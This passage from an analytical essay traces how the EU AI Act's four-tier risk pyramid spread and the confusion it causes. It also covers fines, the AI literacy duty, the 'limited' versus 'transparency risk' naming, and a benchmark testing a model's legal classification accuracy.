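| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | Article 99(3) |
| High-risk duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% | Article 99(4) |
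| Article 50 duties | €15 million or 3% | Article 99(4) |
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | Article 101 |

In each case, the limit is the higher of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for hiding that its interviewer is a chatbot, and up to the same amount for ignoring the high-risk requirements. The actual fines would probably differ, because authorities must consider the gravity, duration and consequences of a breach. National authorities enforce most of the rules for systems, but only the Commission can fine model providers under Article 101.

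For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. The AI Omnibus extended this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category, but only for the lesser breaches. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can therefore be fined at most €3 million for an Article 50 or high-risk breach, but up to €35 million for a prohibited practice.

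### AI literacy

Article 4 applies to providers and deployers at every level of the pyramid. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support the development" of literacy, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones.

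The measures should suit the employees' knowledge, the context in which they use the system, and the people it affects. An employer should therefore do more for recruiters who work with applicant rankings than for office staff whose email has a spam filter. The rule thus takes account of risk without sorting systems into levels. It also covers minimal-risk AI, so the European Commission is wrong, strictly speaking, when it states on its website that the Act introduces no rules for such systems.

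Article 99(4) doesn't list breaches of Article 4, so member states mostly decide the penalties. The exception is companies that the AI Office supervises directly, which include most providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model. Under the new Article 75c, the AI Office can fine these companies up to the €15 million or 3% ceiling for breaching any applicable provision, even one that Article 99(4) doesn't list. If the AI developer sold the interview chatbot itself, it could in principle face such a fine for neglecting AI literacy. The independent software company's penalty would depend on national law.

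## How the four-tier version spread, and the errors it causes

Euronews, a European broadcaster, published the pyramid on 21 April 2021, the day of Vestager's press conference, and credited it to "European Union, 2021". Its article, Liboreiro's *'The higher the risk, the stricter the rule'*, said the Commission had designed a "pyramidal scheme" of minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk. The next morning Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, listed the same four categories in a story that China Daily ran as *European Commission unveils AI regulations* (2021). Neither story mentioned the memorandum's three classes or the possibility of overlap. Both correctly attributed the four categories to the Commission, but later writers increasingly attributed them to the law.

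### From the Commission's categories to the Act's

In July 2021, the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) were still careful to present the four categories as their own adaptation, writing in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Commission distinguishes risk levels "which we adapt to analyse in four categories". They used the categories to organise their article and matched each one to a Title, as the draft called its main parts, so readers could check it against the draft. Unacceptable risks corresponded to Title II, high risks to Title III, limited risks to Title IV and minimal risks to Title IX, which only encouraged voluntary codes.

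The qualification was gone by November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* stated that "the draft AI act distinguishes between" unacceptable, high, limited, and "low or minimal" risk. The memorandum had used "low or minimal" for everything below high risk. The Research Service seems to have combined that category with Vestager's by inserting "limited risk" above it.

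Law firms went further once the Act was final. WilmerHale's *Limited-Risk AI* (2024) discusses "limited-risk AI systems in the meaning of the AI Act" and tells clients that the Commission will review "this list of limited-risk AI systems" every four years. The Act does provide for this review, but it doesn't call the systems on the list "limited-risk". The phrase "limited risk" appears only in recital 53, which is about clerical software.

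Allen & Overy repeated the memorandum's three classes in 2021. A&O Shearman, the firm formed by its later merger, uses "limited-risk AI systems" in *Zooming in on AI* for systems with Article 50 duties, including emotion recognition. The term is misleading for emotion recognition, because permitted emotion recognition systems are also high-risk.

### Official and scholarly use today

The European Commission itself now says that the Act "defines" the four levels. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, a web page for the public, has its own pyramid. Since the AI Omnibus, the Council has added "nudifier" apps at the top, but it still uses "limited risk" for chatbots. Like the Commission, it overlooks the AI literacy duty when it writes that games and spam filters are "not regulated or affected" by the Act.

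The Council gives facial recognition as an example of unacceptable risk, while Liboreiro's 2021 list put it under high risk. Each is partly right, because the classification depends on how the technology is used, and a short example in a pyramid can't show that.

The Belgian regulator BIPT writes that the Act "divides AI systems into four categories" and gives social scoring "by authorities" as an example of a banned practice. The 2021 draft limited the ban to public authorities, but *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* records that the legislators deleted this limit, so the ban also covers companies. BIPT's example isn't false, but a company could wrongly conclude from it that private social scoring is legal.

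Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is more careful. Its *Risk levels* explains that the levels apply only to AI systems, that general-purpose models have separate rules, and that transparency duties are added to the high-risk requirements when both apply. But it is inconsistent about the lower half of the pyramid. It lists product recommendations among applications with "no or minimal rules", then later puts recommendation algorithms under limited risk, with transparency obligations. Article 50 contains no duty for an algorithm that only chooses which products a shop displays.

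Encyclopedia entries list the same four levels and add general-purpose AI as an extra category. Even scholars who deny that the Act is truly risk-based start from the four categories. Gil Gasiola found only a few critics of the pyramid in the legal literature and cited four publications that reprint the graphic, including a conference paper on air traffic management for drones.

Some of this copying is documented. Euronews credited the source of its graphic, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius said what they had adapted, and other researchers cite the Commission's website. In other cases it is an inference. BIPT's phrase about authorities suggests that its staff worked from material about the draft, but they may have chosen a familiar example. A shared list of four levels doesn't show who copied whom, since most writers could have taken it directly from the Commission.

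### From "limited risk" to "transparency risk"

Commission officials used both "limited risk" and "transparency risk" as names for the same tier in 2021. The Commission's website changed from the first name to the second, probably between June 2025 and September 2026. Gil Gasiola's drawing of the pyramid has a "limited risk" layer and is based on the Commission's page, which he lists as accessed on 4 June 2025. A copy of the page from 21 September 2026 has the heading "Transparency risk". The earlier date is less certain, because Gasiola gives the same access date for many other web sources and may only have been checking his links.

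A University of Twente page gives some support for this dating. In June 2025 the university defined limited risk as "the risks associated with lack of transparency in AI usage". The European Commission now describes transparency risk as "the risks associated with a need for transparency around the use of AI". The university probably copied an earlier version of the Commission's page. If so, the Commission was already describing a kind of risk under the heading "limited risk", and the new heading, "transparency risk", fits the description better.

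The Commission adopted the new name in its guidelines before it changed the website. Its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) list "four different risk categories", including "transparency risk". But in the communication that accompanied them in February 2025, the European Commission (2025) wrote only of "different risk categories". Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, also give no number. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), which introduces the guidelines on Article 50, gives the number again in July.

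So the Commission has renamed the layer but kept the four levels. Repeating them doesn't make them part of the law. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the Commission notes that such guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The new name, "transparency risk", has spread slowly. inimoigustegiid.ee's *Risk levels*, part of an Estonian human rights guide, uses it, but the Council and the Belgian and German regulators don't. Pingen's (2025) news item, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, listed the levels as "unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal", although the guidelines it reported on say "transparency risk". Pingen probably knew the old name, "limited risk", from elsewhere.

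"Transparency risk" is the better name because it doesn't suggest that the danger is small, but it can cause a different confusion because high-risk systems have their own transparency requirements. Utrecht University's *Limited and minimal risk AI* tells staff and students that transparency obligations under Article 13 apply to all AI systems. Article 13 covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to a spam filter. It requires providers to make those systems understandable to deployers and to supply instructions.

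### Why the pyramid lasted

Gil Gasiola attributes the pyramid's success to the novelty, length and complexity of the Act, which made an official summary attractive. This is plausible, though he doesn't test it. *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, by Christakis and Karathanasis, reports that practitioners felt overwhelmed by the text, which ran to 252 pages in early 2024. Few people who need only a paragraph about the Act will read that much to check the Commission's summary.

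The order of the chapters also helped the four-tier version spread, because a reader who has the pyramid in mind will find roughly what they expect in the Act. The legislators kept the draft's order, with the prohibitions in Chapter II, the high-risk rules in Chapter III and the transparency duties in Chapter IV. They list these three responses in the same order in recital 26.

General-purpose AI could have ended this correspondence. Christakis and Karathanasis recount that after the release of ChatGPT, some negotiators wanted to classify all of it as high-risk, while others objected that most uses, such as writing poetry, aren't dangerous. The legislators instead created a separate category, systemic risk, for the most powerful models. This left the original parts in place, so the Commission could keep its pyramid and explain the new rules beside it.

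### One name, several meanings

The Act doesn't define "limited risk", so writers can use the term for different things without contradicting any article. In its summary of the Act, *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) lists five classes: prohibited systems, high-risk systems, general-purpose systems, systems with special transparency obligations, and limited-risk systems. It describes limited-risk systems as subject only to voluntary codes, so its "limited risk" is the Commission's "minimal risk".

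| Source | What has "limited risk" | Rules that the source mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 53 of the Act | Narrow procedural tasks, such as finding duplicate applications | Documentation and registration, under Articles 6 and 49 |
| Council of the EU | Chatbots and systems that generate content | Transparency duties |
| Bundesnetzagentur | Most commercial applications, including recommendation algorithms | Transparency duties, plus high-risk requirements where both apply |
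| *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* | Article 50 systems and general-purpose models without systemic risk | Transparency duties, model documentation and a copyright policy |
| Autischer and colleagues | Systems outside the four other classes | Voluntary codes only |

Because of these differences, a company could wrongly conclude that it doesn't have to tell customers they are talking to a machine. It might learn from the Council that its chatbot has limited risk, and then read in the article by Autischer and colleagues that limited-risk systems have no mandatory duties. This couldn't happen if both sources used the phrase "systems covered by Article 50" instead.

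### A benchmark with four labels

Researchers have also built the four levels into a test for AI. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure how well software can help companies comply with the Act. The paper acknowledges that the Act's provisions don't always use the four labels, but adopts them because EU institutions do, citing the Commission's website.

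The researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, write 339 short scenarios. Each describes a system's purpose, its input data, its field of use, and whether the company is its provider or deployer. They wrote a separate prompt for each level. For prohibited systems, for example, they gave the model the text of Article 5 and told it to write scenarios that clearly violate it. Each scenario's correct label was therefore the level its prompt was written for.

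The researchers turned Articles 5 and 6 into flowcharts for the upper two levels. The lower two were harder, and they based "limited risk" on Articles 50 and 10 and "minimal risk" on the absence of any of these triggers. But Article 10 sets data requirements for high-risk systems, so a system with duties under it is already high-risk. Elsewhere they describe limited-risk systems as operating "in or adjacent to critical domains" without posing significant harm. That description is closer to the Article 6(3) exemption than to Article 50, which can apply to a chatbot in any domain.

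They then tested a second model, mistral-small3.2, which received relevant articles of the Act with each scenario and had to answer with one of the four labels. In the results below, precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that were correct, and recall is the share of scenarios with that label that the model correctly identified. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low. The last column follows from the recall figures.

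| Label | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 | about 8 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | about 10 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 | about 10 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 | about 70 |

The model correctly labelled only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios. It used the label "limited" about 145 times, and about 71 of these were wrong. The model missed only 18 prohibited or high-risk scenarios, so at least 50 or so of the scenarios wrongly labelled "limited" must have been minimal-risk. It used "minimal" about 30 times and was wrong only once. A company that relied on the model would often look for transparency duties that it didn't have, but would hardly ever wrongly conclude that it had none.

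Davvetas and colleagues expected this pattern because, they write, the Act has explicit rules for the prohibited and high-risk classes but doesn't clearly define limited and minimal risk. The results fit this explanation, but they don't show that the pyramid caused the errors. The researchers tested one small model and call the experiment a showcase, not a full evaluation. They checked the generated scenarios only informally and say that lawyers still need to validate the dataset.

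The wording of the test may also have contributed. The prompt listed the four labels without defining them, and asked the model to consider privacy, potential misuse and civil liberties. Almost any software raises some such concern, so the model may have classed harmless systems as "limited" for that reason. A better test would give the model the same scenarios twice, once with the four labels and once with separate questions about Articles 5, 6 and 50. If it did much better with the questions, the labels would be the likely cause of the errors.

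### The pyramid as a first explanation

Most people who see the pyramid will never have to classify an AI system. In April 2021, Euronews readers mainly wanted to know what the EU planned to do about AI, and Liboreiro could tell them in four bullet points, one for each level. This is a good summary for someone with no duties under the Act. An explanation of every overlap and exemption would be more accurate, but far fewer people would finish it.

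Gil Gasiola agrees that visual tools can help people understand and comply with complex laws, but he objects to the pyramid, especially for companies that use it to find their duties. The German regulator's page partly addresses this objection by keeping the pyramid and explaining the overlap and the separate rules for models in only a few sentences.

In early 2024, Christakis and Karathanasis drew a pyramid with five layers. They put general-purpose models with systemic risk in a layer between limited and high risk, and other general-purpose models in the limited-risk layer. They note that a system can belong to both the systemic-risk and high-risk layers if someone uses it for a purpose listed in Annex III.

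Some of their colleagues wanted to put systemic risk above high risk, because the most powerful models could harm a whole society. Christakis and Karathanasis replied that such harm might never happen, and that providers of high-risk systems have stricter duties, including a conformity assessment before marketing. The disagreement is about what height in the pyramid means. Systemic risk belongs near the top if height means the worst possible harm, since the legislators had in mind dangers such as help with developing biological weapons, but the lower position is easier to defend if height means the strictness of the rules.

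The layer also had to be narrower than its position implied, because probably only two models, GPT-4 and Gemini, exceeded the computation threshold at the time. Christakis and Karathanasis therefore made it very thin, and expected its size to change with technical progress and changes to the threshold. Their graphic covers more of the law than the Commission's, but newcomers need more help to read it. They suspected that the Commission might leave systemic risk out of its own pyramid to avoid further controversy, and in September 2026 its website still showed only four levels.
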